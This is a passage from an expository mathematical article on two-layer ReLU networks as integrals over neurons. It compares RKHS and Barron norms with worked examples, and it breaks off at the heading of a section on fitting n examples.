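# Function spaces for two-layer neural networks: integrals over neurons, the RKHS norm and the Barron norm

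## What is a two-layer network, and why describe it by a space of functions?

A two-layer neural network is a weighted sum of simple nonlinear functions of its input. Each of those simple functions is a neuron: it takes a vector x of d numbers, forms a linear combination w·x, adds a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to the result. With m neurons the network is

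f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

The number m is the width, the w's are input weights and the a's are output weights. The first layer holds the neurons and the second adds them up. Some authors count only the first layer and call the same network "one-hidden-layer" or "shallow". Practical networks are usually much deeper. Theorists still study two-layer networks because they are the simplest networks in which training can change the features as well as how they are combined, and because it is possible to prove things about them.

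The activation here is nearly always the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A single ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other. In one dimension, two ReLU neurons add up to the absolute value, |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x).

The ReLU is also 1-homogeneous, meaning that σ(ct) = cσ(t) for every c ≥ 0. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weight therefore leaves the function unchanged. We can remove this redundancy by normalizing each neuron. Let z = (x, 1) be the input with a 1 appended, and let u = (w, b), so that the bias becomes one more input weight and w·x + b = u·z. We then divide u by its length and multiply the output weight by that same length. Each neuron is now described by a direction v, which is a point on the unit sphere in R^(d+1), and a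 signed number, which is the amount of that neuron in the network.

### Why not describe the network by its weights?

A network of width m has m(d + 2) parameters, but studying the network through them works badly. Rosasco explains why in *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, a set of MIT lecture slides, by contrasting networks with linear models. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, adding two weight vectors adds the two functions, and the length of w is a sensible measure of the size of f, but neither holds for a network.

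Two-layer networks of a fixed width are not closed under addition, because in general the sum of two networks of width m needs width 2m. For example, when d = 1, the one-neuron networks σ(x) and −σ(−x) sum to the function x. Adding their parameters instead gives the zero function, since the output weights 1 and −1 cancel, as do the input weights 1 and −1. No other choice of parameters gives x at width one, because a constant times a single neuron never changes sign and x does.

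The size of the parameters isn't a reliable measure of the function either. A neuron with output weight 1 and input weight 1 computes the same function as one with output weight 100 and input weight 1/100, yet their parameter vectors have lengths of about 1.4 and 100. Reordering the neurons, or splitting one into two copies with half the output weight each, also leaves the function unchanged. A statement about the parameters therefore describes the function only if it accounts for all these equivalent choices.

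If the width is unlimited, the sum of two networks stays in the class, but the class then includes almost every function. By the universal approximation theorem, two-layer networks with any non-polynomial activation can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) remark in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that polynomials have the same property but are still of limited use in high dimensions. The theorem does not specify how many neurons are needed for a given accuracy. Separating easy functions from hard ones requires a quantity assigned to each function.

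### The curse of dimensionality, and what a norm does about it

Suppose we have n examples of inputs with their correct outputs and want a function that also does well on new inputs. We have to assume something about the target function. A mild assumption is that it is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most a constant times r. In high dimension this assumption is far too weak. The d-dimensional unit cube divides into about ε^(−d) small cells of side ε, and a Lipschitz function can have a small bump or dip in each cell independently of the others, so examples from one cell don't help predict the bump or dip in another.

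Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, quotes the matching lower bound, which says that learning a general Lipschitz function of d variables to excess risk ε (the error beyond that of the best possible predictor) takes at least on the order of ε^(−max(d, 2)) examples. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a hundred examples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality. Linear functions avoid it, since learning them takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or about a thousand in ten dimensions. But a linear model underfits badly when the target isn't linear, so we would like a much richer class of functions for which the number of examples needed still doesn't grow exponentially with dimension.

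The same curse affects the size of the model. Classical schemes built on polynomials, splines or truncated Fourier series have an error of order m^(−α/d) with m parameters, where α is the number of derivatives the target has. With α = 1, an error of 0.1 requires on the order of 10^d parameters.

The Monte Carlo method estimates a function's average over a high-dimensional region by drawing m points at random and averaging the function's values at those points. The mean squared error is the variance of the function's values divided by m, whatever the dimension. This matters here because one can write a two-layer network as an integral over neurons and then sample from it.

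A norm on functions is what turns that observation into a budget. It assigns each function a size ‖f‖ that scales when f scales, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Two kinds of error have to fit within the budget. Approximation error is the distance from the target to the best network of width m. Estimation error comes from having only n examples: pass a high-degree polynomial through evenly spaced points of the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) and it hits every one of them, then swings wildly in between. E and colleagues ask for a single norm that controls both, in the form

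squared error ≲ ‖f‖²/m + ‖f‖/√n,

up to constants and logarithms, where f is the target. For a target of norm 1, bringing each term down to 0.01 takes about 100 neurons and 10,000 examples. For a target of norm 10 it takes 10,000 neurons and a million examples. A function is cheap when its norm is small, and that is all the word will mean.

The bound is attractive because the dimension d appears in neither exponent, but ‖f‖ can still depend on d. If the norm grows exponentially with d for the functions of interest, the curse of dimensionality remains. The form of the bound therefore proves little until we know which functions have a modest norm.

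The bound on estimation error, by contrast, need not depend on width. In the lecture notes *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, Bach (2026) considers networks with neurons scaled to length at most one and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most D. For inputs of bounded length and a loss of bounded slope, the largest gap between training error and true error over all such networks is of order D/√n, however many neurons they have.

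Numerical analysts have long used Sobolev and Besov norms, which measure derivatives. Piecewise polynomials approximate a function at a given rate exactly when it lies in the corresponding Sobolev or Besov space. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, object to using these spaces for networks because they belong to approximation schemes that suffer from the curse of dimensionality. They want a space with a similar two-way match for networks, so that networks can easily approximate every function in the space, and every function that networks with bounded weights can approach is in the space. They add that in high dimension the Monte Carlo rate is about the best any method can achieve, so comparing rates reveals little and methods have to be compared by their norms.

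### Measures and kernels

What follows uses two mathematical tools. The first is the signed measure, a distribution of positive and negative weight, here over neuron directions. The weight can be concentrated at single points, spread out with a density, or both. The measure's total variation is the total weight with both signs counted as positive. For example, a measure with weight +3 on a direction v₁ and −2 on another direction v₂ has net weight 1 and total variation 5, and it corresponds to the network 3σ(v₁·z) − 2σ(v₂·z). Every finite network corresponds to a measure concentrated on m points, and the general case is f(x) = ∫ σ(v·z) dμ(v). Adding two measures adds the corresponding functions, so f depends linearly on μ, even though it does not depend linearly on the network's weights.

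The second is the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that acts as a similarity between two inputs. Formally it is an inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ between feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. Each kernel comes with its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. "Hilbert" means that the norm comes from an inner product, as ordinary length does. "Reproducing" means that one can read off the value of f at x by taking an inner product with the kernel:

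f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩.

The simplest example is k(x, x′) = x·x′. Its RKHS consists of the linear functions f(x) = w·x, and the norm of f is the length of w. The inner product of f with k(x, ·) is w·x = f(x), as the reproducing property requires. This property implies that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ √k(x, x), so two functions that are close in the norm are close at every point.

Kernels are popular because they make infinite-dimensional problems computable. If one fits n examples with a penalty on the squared RKHS norm, the best function is a combination of k(x₁, ·), …, k(xₙ, ·), and only n coefficients remain to be found. Neurons supply a kernel of their own. Fix a probability distribution τ over directions, for instance the uniform one, and average the product of a neuron's two responses:

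k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(v·z) σ(v·z′) dτ(v).

The RKHS of this kernel contains the functions produced by spreading weight over the sphere with a square-integrable density. Its norm, ‖f‖_H, is the smallest root-mean-square density that produces f. The Barron norm, ‖f‖_B, uses total variation instead of the root-mean-square density. In the Barron space, a small norm still means small values at each point. But, as Rosasco stresses, the space has no kernel, so the problem can no longer be reduced to finding n coefficients on known functions.

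### Where the two spaces came from

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied activations that rise from 0 to 1 and measured the target by an integral over its Fourier transform, with high frequencies weighted more heavily. When that integral is finite, m adjustable neurons reach a squared error of order 1/m, whereas no fixed set of m basis functions can beat order m^(−2/d) over the whole class. Barron also warned that the Fourier quantity can itself be exponentially large in d, and that nobody knew an algorithm that provably finds good networks in polynomial time. A norm defined directly by the neurons, with no Fourier transform, is called the variation norm, for which Bach cites Kůrková and Sanguineti (2001), among others. Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues moved from approximation to learning in *Convex Neural Networks*. They imagined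 a network that already contains every possible neuron, so that only the output weights remain to be learned, and penalized the sum of those weights' absolute values. This makes the problem convex, and for the hinge loss, a standard loss in classification, some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons, but finding the next neuron to add can be NP-hard. Bach then compared the absolute-value penalty with the squared one and obtained two spaces, F1 with the variation norm and F2 with the RKHS norm. E, Ma and Wu arrived at F1 from numerical analysis and named it the Barron space. For the ReLU the two definitions agree, though E, Ma and Wu measure input weights by the sum of their absolute values, which can raise the norm by a factor of up to √(d + 1) over the Euclidean convention. The Barron norm differs from Barron's own Fourier quantity, now often called the spectral Barron norm. A version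 of the Fourier quantity with squared frequencies, together with the target's value and slope at the origin, bounds the Barron norm from above.

### Two regimes of training

The two norms describe functions. Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights step by step to reduce the training error, and whether either norm is relevant to this process depends largely on how one scales the network.

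In the kernel regime, the weights hardly move during training and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Training in this regime amounts to fitting with a fixed kernel, and an RKHS norm describes the result.

In the mean-field regime, the output is an average over the m neurons, and the neuron directions move by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, connected this regime to the variation norm for classification with the logistic loss. Their result holds under conditions that include an unproved assumption that training converges.

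The difference matters because the two norms can differ greatly in size. A single neuron, the simplest function a network can represent, has Barron norm at most 1 but in general lies outside the RKHS. Which functions have a small norm in each regime, and how much does a small norm reduce the number of neurons, the number of examples and the computing time needed?

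## How does a finite network become an integral over neurons?

Both norms start from a signed measure over neuron directions, so we first need to turn a network's weights into such a measure. From here on, w includes the bias, so it is a vector in R^(d+1). A neuron contributes aσ(w·z) to the output, with z = (x, 1) as before.

### From weights to point masses

For a neuron with w ≠ 0 and direction v = w/‖w‖, the rescaling to length one reads

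aσ(w·z) = aσ(‖w‖ v·z) = a‖w‖ σ(v·z).

The neuron is therefore a point mass of size a‖w‖ at the direction v. (If w = 0 the neuron outputs σ(0) = 0 and we can drop it.)

For example, take two inputs, no biases, and the network

f(x) = 2σ(3x₁ + 4x₂) − σ(−5x₂).

The input weights (3, 4) have length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), so this neuron becomes a mass of 2 × 5 = 10 at (0.6, 0.8). The other neuron becomes a mass of −5 at (0, −1). (We omit the bias coordinate, which is zero in both directions.) The new form is f(x) = 10σ(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 5σ(−x₂), and the total variation is 15. At x = (1, 1) both formulas give 14.

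Here 15 is also the path norm, the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the neurons. The path norm equals the total variation unless neurons with opposite signs share a direction. If we add the neuron −σ(6x₁ + 8x₂), its mass of −10 cancels the 10 already at (0.6, 0.8), so the path norm rises to 25 while the total variation drops to 5. The equivalent choices of weights that made the parameters a poor description of the function all give the same measure.

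Nothing forces the mass to sit at finitely many points, since the integral f(x) = ∫ σ(v·z) dμ(v) is defined for any signed measure with finite total variation. One function that needs a spread-out measure is x² on the interval [0, 1]. No finite ReLU network computes it exactly, since every such network is piecewise linear, but

x² = 2 ∫₀¹ σ(x − t) dt,

because σ(x − t) is x − t for t < x and zero afterwards. The neuron σ(x − t) has input weights (1, −t), of length √(1 + t²). On the circle of directions the measure is therefore a smear of weight along an arc, with total variation 2∫₀¹ √(1 + t²) dt, or about 2.3. The factor 2 in front is the second derivative of x². For any twice-differentiable function on [0, 1], Taylor's theorem gives f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫₀¹ f″(t)σ(x − t) dt, and *Neural network integral representations with the ReLU activation function* (2019) uses this dependence on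 the second derivative to interpret a network's weights.

Finite networks can approximate any function f given by the integral. If we cut the sphere into small cells and move each cell's net mass to a single point in it, we get a finite network close to f, with no more total variation than before. Conversely, E and colleagues prove that if networks of any width, all with path norm at most Q, converge at every input in the unit cube to a continuous function, then that function is an integral over neurons with total variation at most Q. The proof uses the fact that the sphere is compact, so a sequence of measures on it with bounded total variation has a subsequence that converges to another measure on the sphere. The integrals then converge too, because σ(v·z) is continuous in v.

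Because f is linear in μ, a training loss that is convex in the network's output is also convex in μ, though it is usually not convex in the weights. However, E and Wojtowytsch (2020) point out in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* that optimizing over measures is hard in practice and that μ alone does not determine what gradient descent will do. The derivative of aσ(w·z) with respect to a grows with ‖w‖, and its derivative with respect to w grows with |a|, so training moves a neuron with a = 2 and ‖w‖ = 5 differently from one with a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 1, even though the two can be the same point mass.

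### Three forms of the same integral

To follow training, it helps to keep all the parameters. We can let ρ be a probability distribution over pairs (a, w) and write

f(x) = E[aσ(w·z)].

A finite network with a factor 1/m in front has this form, with probability 1/m on each neuron. E and colleagues define the Barron space this way. An intermediate form uses a probability distribution π over directions and a single output weight a(v) for each direction:

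f(x) = ∫ a(v)σ(v·z) dπ(v).

To get from ρ to a signed measure, E and Wojtowytsch project onto the sphere and then average out the output weight:

1. Replace each pair (a, w) by the pair (a‖w‖, w/‖w‖). The function doesn't change, by homogeneity.
2. Let π be the resulting distribution of directions, and let a(v) be the average of a‖w‖ over all neurons that point in direction v.
3. Multiply the two: dμ(v) = a(v) dπ(v).

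The example network looks like this in the three forms:

| Form | What represents the function | The example |
|---|---|---|
| E[aσ(w·z)] | A probability distribution over (a, w) | Probability 1/2 on a = 4, w = (3, 4); 1/2 on a = −2, w = (0, −5) |
| ∫ a(v)σ(v·z) dπ(v) | A distribution of directions and an output weight for each | Probability 1/2 and output weight 20 at (0.6, 0.8); 1/2 and −10 at (0, −1) |
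| ∫ σ(v·z) dμ(v) | A signed measure on the sphere | Mass 10 at (0.6, 0.8); −5 at (0, −1) |

The averaging in step 2 discards information because positive and negative output weights in the same direction can cancel. The integral ∫|a(v)| dπ(v) is therefore at most E[|a|‖w‖], and it is smaller whenever such cancellation occurs. For example, a common initialization makes (a, w) and (−a, w) equally likely. Then a(v) = 0 for every v, and the infinitely wide network computes the zero function, although E[|a|‖w‖] is positive.

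Going back from μ to a probability distribution with output weights is easy and can be done in many ways. One is to divide the absolute value of μ by its total variation to get the probability distribution, and to give every direction an output weight of the same size. In the example, this puts probability 2/3 on (0.6, 0.8) with output weight 15, and probability 1/3 on (0, −1) with output weight −15. These probabilities and weights differ from those in the table, but their products are still 10 and −5.

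We lose that freedom once we fix π in advance, for instance as the uniform distribution τ. Then μ must have a density relative to τ, which rules out the point masses of a finite network because they have no density. But Bach notes that every signed measure is a limit of measures with densities. To approximate the mass of 10 at (0.6, 0.8), for example, we spread 10 units evenly over a small cap around that direction and shrink the cap. The total stays at 10 while the density grows without bound. Unlike the Barron norm, the RKHS norm requires π to be fixed in advance.

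Chizat and Bach use a different projection. They treat (a, w) as one vector in R^(d+2) and project it onto the unit sphere. Doubling this vector multiplies aσ(w·z) by four, so they weight each neuron by its squared length, a² + ‖w‖². The sign of a is part of the direction, so non-negative measures suffice. The neuron with a = 2 and ‖w‖ = 5 gets weight 29. If we rebalance it to a = ‖w‖ = √10, its weight falls to 20, the least possible, which is twice the mass of 10 found above. The resulting norm is twice the Barron norm, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. This follows from the inequality a² + ‖w‖² ≥ 2|a|‖w‖, which is also why weight decay can act as a penalty on total variation.

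### Different measures, the same function

Even on the sphere, the measure for a given function is not unique. To see exactly how it fails, write the ReLU as σ(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. The integral splits accordingly:

f(x) = ½ z·∫ v dμ(v) + ½ ∫ |v·z| dμ(v).

Any signed measure μ is the sum of an even part, with equal masses at v and −v, and an odd part, with opposite masses at v and −v. The odd part contributes nothing to ∫ |v·z| dμ(v), since |v·z| is the same at both points, so it affects the function only through the first moment ∫ v dμ(v). The even part contributes nothing to this moment, since v and −v cancel. An odd measure with zero first moment therefore represents the zero function.

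Such measures are easy to build. Since σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, a mass of +1 at v and −1 at −v gives the linear function v·z, and linear functions can cancel. Place these six masses:

- +1 at (0.6, 0.8) and −1 at the opposite point;
- −0.6 at (1, 0) and +0.6 at the opposite point;
- −0.8 at (0, 1) and +0.8 at the opposite point.

The pairs give 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, −0.6x₁ and −0.8x₂, which sum to zero at every input. Their measure has total variation 4.8. If we subtract ten copies of it from the example network's measure, the function stays the same but the total variation rises from 15 to 43. Larger multiples make the total variation as large as we like. Any norm on functions therefore has to take an infimum, the greatest lower bound of the penalty over all the measures that represent the function.

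For inputs ranging over all of R^d, *Nonconvex penalization for sparse neural networks* (Pieper and Petrosyan, 2020) gives the odd measures with zero first moment as the only measures that represent the zero function. The set should also allow arbitrary mass at the neuron with zero input weights and bias −1. This neuron outputs σ(−1) = 0 for every input, so mass there doesn't change the function, but a mass at that point alone is not an odd measure.

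On a bounded set of inputs, more combinations of neurons represent zero. In the unit ball, a neuron whose bias is at least as large in absolute value as the length of its other weights has no kink inside the ball. It is zero on the ball if the bias is negative and linear there if the bias is positive. Any other neuron has a kink inside, and only the neuron with the opposite direction has its kink in the same place. *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* (2023) uses this to show that a finite network is zero on the ball exactly when the kinks cancel in opposite pairs and the linear functions left over sum to zero.

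Spread-out measures on a bounded set are less constrained. E and Wojtowytsch give the example x₁² + x₂² on the unit disk. We can write each square as an integral of neurons along its own axis, as with x² above, using neurons that face both ways. But x₁² + x₂² is also the sum of two squares along axes rotated by 45 degrees, which use different neurons. The two integrals agree on the disk but differ farther out. With kinks only inside the disk, the original axes give 19 at the point (10, 0) and the rotated axes give about 26. The difference of the two measures therefore represents zero on the disk, but it isn't odd. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that on a bounded open set the measures representing zero span an infinite-dimensional space, even after one removes the simple symmetries. A function's norm can therefore depend on the set of inputs where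 we require the formula to hold, and shrinking that set can lower the norm but not raise it.

E and Wojtowytsch handle all of this by treating two measures as the same whenever they give the same function on the data. Each function then corresponds to a class of measures, and its Barron norm is the smallest total variation in the class. Bach shows that some measure attains this minimum, again because the sphere is compact.

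### Activations other than the ReLU

Powers of the ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0)^k, need only small changes. Since σ(cu) = c^k σ(u) for c > 0, a neuron becomes a mass of a‖w‖^k at v. With k = 2, the neuron 2σ(3x₁ + 4x₂) has mass 50 instead of 10. The split into even and odd parts also carries over. Up to a polynomial, a neuron is even when k is odd and odd when k is even, a fact that *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLUᵏ Activation Function* (2025) uses on the sphere. Apart from that polynomial, only the part of the measure with the same parity affects the function.

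The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and tanh are not homogeneous. Making w longer turns a gentle slope into nearly a jump, and changing the output weight cannot undo that. We therefore have to keep the length of w and integrate over R^(d+1) instead of the sphere.

One option is to restrict w to a bounded set and use total variation as before. E and colleagues object that this gives neurons with the same output weight the same penalty, whether they are nearly flat or nearly a jump, and so gives loose bounds for simple functions. A penalty of |a|‖w‖, as for the ReLU, fails for the sigmoid. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at 0, so the constant function 1 is a neuron with a = 2 and w = 0, and its penalty would be 0. E and colleagues use |a|(‖w‖ + 1), where ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. The added 1 raises the penalty for that constant function to 2.

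On an unbounded parameter set even the existence of the integral is in doubt. Put mass 2^(−j) at the point 4^j v for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The total mass is 1, but with the ReLU the contributions at an input with v·z > 0 are 2^j v·z, and their sum is infinite. Bartolucci, Carioni and colleagues (2024), in *A Lipschitz spaces view of infinitely wide shallow neural networks*, study activations whose slope is bounded and control the far-away mass with a moment term, charging

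∫ (1 + ‖w‖^p) d|μ|(w),

where |μ| counts negative mass as positive. They prove that for p > 1 the penalized training problem has a solution. For p = 1 it can fail to have one, and the ReLU shows why. Replace a neuron (a, w) by (a/R, Rw) with R > 1. The function is unchanged, and the cost goes from |a| + |a|‖w‖ to |a|/R + |a|‖w‖. A larger R is always cheaper, so the mass runs off to infinity and no nonzero measure is optimal. Keeping the ReLU's directions on the sphere avoids the problem. So does p = 2, for which the cheapest length of w is exactly 1 and each neuron costs 2|a|‖w‖.

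Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On generalized Barron spaces for shallow neural networks*, let the penalty depend on the activation. They pick a positive, non-decreasing function φ that grows at least as fast as σ, and use the penalty ∫ φ(‖w‖) d|μ|(w), where ‖w‖ is again the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. This always gives a complete normed space of bounded functions on the unit cube. For the ReLU, φ(r) = 1 + r^t gives the same space for every t ≥ 1, with a norm between one and two times the usual one, because rescaling each neuron to length 1 removes the effect of the extra growth. With the complex exponential as activation and φ(r) = (1 + r)^s for s ≥ 1, the integral over neurons becomes a Fourier integral and the space is the spectral Barron space.

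For activations that are not homogeneous, φ can change which functions belong to the space. Lu and Zhang take the sine as activation with φ(r) = 1 + r and sum the terms 26^(−i) π^(−1) sin(13^i πx) over i = 1, 2, 3, … The total charge is finite, about 1.01, so the sum belongs to the space. Its derivative is a Weierstrass function, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. With φ(r) = 1 + r², every function in the space has bounded weak second derivatives, so the sum no longer belongs to it.

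## How do the RKHS norm and the Barron norm price the same function?

Both norms charge a function for the cheapest signed measure that represents it, and they differ only in how they count the cost. The Barron norm is the smallest total variation:

‖f‖_B = inf { |μ|(sphere) : f(x) = ∫ σ(v·z) dμ(v) for every input x }.

For the RKHS norm, μ must have a density p relative to the uniform distribution τ, and the cost is the root mean square of that density:

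‖f‖_H = inf { (∫ p(v)² dτ(v))^(1/2) : f(x) = ∫ p(v)σ(v·z) dτ(v) for every input x }.

If no square-integrable density represents f, then ‖f‖_H is infinite.

We can see the difference by replacing the sphere with 100 directions, each with probability 1/100. If we put a weight of 1 on a single direction, the density is 100 there and 0 elsewhere. The total variation is 1, but the root mean square of the density is √(100²/100) = 10. If we instead put a weight of 0.01 on every direction, the density is 1 everywhere, and the total variation and root mean square are both 1. With a million directions, putting all the weight on one would still give a total variation of 1, but the root mean square would be 1,000.

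### Why the Barron norm is never the larger one

When μ has a density p, its total variation is the average of |p| over the sphere. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

∫ p² dτ = (∫ |p| dτ)² + (variance of |p| over the sphere).

The variance cannot be negative, so the root mean square is at least the total variation. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. It holds for every density that represents f, and the Barron norm also allows measures without a density, so

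‖f‖_B ≤ ‖f‖_H.

Every function in the RKHS therefore belongs to the Barron space. For a single density p, the quantities that the two norms minimize are equal exactly when |p| is constant. For example, p = 1 gives a multiple of ‖z‖ = √(1 + ‖x‖²), and over all of R^d both norms of that function are 1. The more unevenly a function has to spread its weight over directions, the more the two norms differ.

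### Why squaring the density gives a kernel

Bach proves that ‖f‖_H is the norm of an RKHS. Let T map a density p to the function ∫ p(v)σ(v·z) dτ(v), and let N be the set of densities that T sends to zero. Square-integrable densities have an inner product, ∫ pq dτ, so we can split any density that represents f into a part in N and a part perpendicular to N. The part in N adds to the density's L²(τ) norm without changing the function. Removing it leaves the density for f with the smallest norm, which we call p_f. It is unique because any two densities for f differ by an element of N.

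We can now define the inner product of two functions as

⟨f, g⟩ = ∫ p_f(v) p_g(v) dτ(v).

What remains is to find the kernel. Fix an input x′, with z′ = (x′, 1), and take the density q(v) = σ(v·z′). It represents the function

k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(v·z)σ(v·z′) dτ(v).

The density q may not be the cheapest one for k(·, x′), but it differs from the cheapest by an element of N, and p_f is perpendicular to N. Therefore

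⟨f, k(·, x′)⟩ = ∫ p_f(v)σ(v·z′) dτ(v) = f(x′),

which is the reproducing property.

For the ReLU this kernel has a closed form. If φ is the angle between z and z′, then

k(x, x′) = ‖z‖‖z′‖ / (2π(d + 1)) · ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ).

This is the arc-cosine kernel, named for the arccosine in φ = arccos(z·z′/(‖z‖‖z′‖)). At φ = 0 it equals ‖z‖²/(2(d + 1)), the average squared output of a neuron with a random direction. At φ = 90° it is smaller by a factor of π. For inputs in the unit ball, φ never exceeds 90°, because each z lies within 45° of the bias axis.

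No comparable argument works for total variation, because this norm does not come from an inner product and "perpendicular to N" has no meaning. A function can be represented by several measures that all have the smallest possible total variation.

### One neuron, spread over a cap

Take a direction v₀ and spread a weight of 1 evenly over all directions within an angle θ of it. Let c be the share of the sphere that this cap covers. The density is 1/c on the cap and 0 elsewhere. Its total variation is 1 for every θ, and its root mean square is

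(c · 1/c²)^(1/2) = c^(−1/2).

A density with a smaller mean square might represent the same function. For ReLU neurons and inputs ranging over all of R^d, the odd part of a density affects the function only through its first moment. Half of our density is odd. The even half equals 1/(2c) on the cap and on the opposite cap, so its mean square is 2c · 1/(4c²) = 1/(2c). Every density that represents the function has this same even part, so the RKHS norm is at least (2c)^(−1/2) and at most c^(−1/2).

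We can in fact compute it exactly. Let M be the first moment ∫ v dμ(v), a vector of length at most 1. The cheapest odd density with this first moment is the linear one, (d + 1)M·v, whose mean square is (d + 1)‖M‖². Hence

‖f‖_H² = 1/(2c) + (d + 1)‖M‖².

For d = 20 and a cap of 30 degrees, c is about 9.6 × 10⁻⁸. The first term is then about 5.2 million and the second about 16, so the RKHS norm is about 2,290, close to the lower bound. Other caps in the same dimension give:

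| Cap angle θ (d = 20) | Share of the sphere | Total variation | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 60° | 0.0089 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 30° | 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 2,290 |
| 10° | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 95 million |

In 21 dimensions, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to v₀, so a 30-degree cap around v₀ covers very little of the sphere. A density of total mass 1 must cover at least 1% of the sphere to have a root mean square of 10 or less, and even a 60-degree cap covers slightly less than that.

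As θ shrinks to zero, the averaged function converges to the single neuron σ(v₀·z), and the averaged function's RKHS norm grows without bound. That alone doesn't prove that the neuron has infinite RKHS norm, since some unrelated density might represent it. But no density can, because the even part of every measure that represents the neuron has point masses of 1/2 at v₀ and −v₀, and a measure with a density has no point masses. The neuron's RKHS norm is therefore infinite. Its Barron norm over R^d is exactly 1, because the even part alone has total variation 1.

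The exception is the neuron with zero input weights and a positive bias. It computes a constant, which a linear density can represent. The constant function 1 has an RKHS norm of 2√(d + 1), or about 9.2 for d = 20, and a Barron norm of 1.

On a bounded set of inputs, more measures represent the zero function, so the norms in the table can be smaller. A neuron with no kink inside the set is linear or zero there and has finite RKHS norm. A neuron whose kink crosses the interior still has infinite RKHS norm, because functions in the RKHS are too smooth to have a kink.

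### The Barron norm as a choice of kernel

The single neuron σ(v₀·z) is not in the RKHS defined by τ because τ spreads its probability over the whole sphere. Any probability distribution π on the sphere can replace τ in the kernel, which gives an RKHS H_π whose norm is the smallest root-mean-square density relative to π. If π puts all its probability on v₀, then H_π contains only the multiples of σ(v₀·z), and the neuron has norm at most 1.

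E and colleagues proved that the Barron space is the union of the spaces H_π over all π. Wu (2021), in *The Barron space*, a set of lecture notes, gives the matching statement for the norms:

‖f‖_B = inf over π of ‖f‖_{H_π}.

The proof has two short halves:

1. Jensen's inequality works for any π, so ‖f‖_B ≤ ‖f‖_{H_π} for every π.
2. Take a measure μ that attains the Barron norm, and let π be |μ| divided by its total variation. Relative to this π, the density of μ is +‖f‖_B where μ is positive and −‖f‖_B where μ is negative. Its root mean square is ‖f‖_B, so ‖f‖_{H_π} ≤ ‖f‖_B.

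The norm in H_π of the network 10σ(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 5σ(−x₂) from the previous section depends on π. If π gives each of the two directions probability 1/2, the densities are 20 and −10, and the norm is √((400 + 100)/2), or about 15.8. If π gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to their masses, the densities are 15 and −15, and the norm is 15. If π is the uniform distribution τ, the norm is infinite.

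The union of the RKHSs H_π is a vector space, although unions of vector spaces usually aren't, because any two of these RKHSs are contained in a third. If f is in H_π and g is in H_π′, let ν be the equal mixture of π and π′. Then π and π′ each have density at most 2 with respect to ν, so f and g both lie in H_ν, with norms at most √2 times their original norms. Since H_ν is a vector space, it also contains f + g.

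Wu describes two-layer networks as an adaptive kernel method, in which one picks the kernel to suit the function. The description is apt, but the best π depends on f, so someone who has to fix a kernel before seeing any data cannot use that π. For any fixed π, the space H_π is much smaller than the Barron space.

The same reweighting explains why a family of norms that look different all agree. E and colleagues define, for p between 1 and infinity,

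‖f‖_{B_p} = inf over ρ of (E[|a|^p ‖w‖^p])^(1/p),

where ρ runs over the probability distributions on neurons (a, w) for which f(x) = E[aσ(w·z)]. For p = ∞ the cost is the largest value of |a|‖w‖. A higher moment is never smaller than a lower one, so B_∞ might seem a much stricter space than B₁. But E and Wojtowytsch point out that one can move all the variation in size from the output weights into the probabilities. Then |a|‖w‖ is the same for every neuron, and all its moments coincide. In the example network, equal probabilities give 15 for p = 1, about 15.8 for p = 2 and 20 for p = ∞. With probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, all three are 15.

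The reweighting changes only probabilities and output weights, never w, so it doesn't need homogeneity. It also works for the penalty |a|(‖w‖ + 1) used by E and colleagues, and those norms coincide too, although they state that the spaces differ with p for activations other than the ReLU. The argument does need freedom to choose the distribution. The RKHS norm fixes the distribution in advance, and the first and second moments can then differ by any factor.

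Spek, Heeringa and colleagues (2023), in *Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, extend the union to other integral representations and again find that the exponent makes no difference. They also show that the Barron space is a reproducing kernel Banach space, a complete normed space in which the norm bounds the value at every point, here by |f(x)| ≤ ‖z‖ ‖f‖_B. Such a space can have a kernel in a looser sense than an RKHS does. For the Barron space, the kernel is the neuron σ(v·z) as a function of an input and a direction. This kernel pairs the Barron space with a second space, which contains functions of the direction v of the form ∫ σ(v·z) dρ(x), where ρ is a signed measure over inputs. Data and parameters swap roles between these two spaces, whereas in an RKHS the two paired spaces are the same.

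### Fitting n examples

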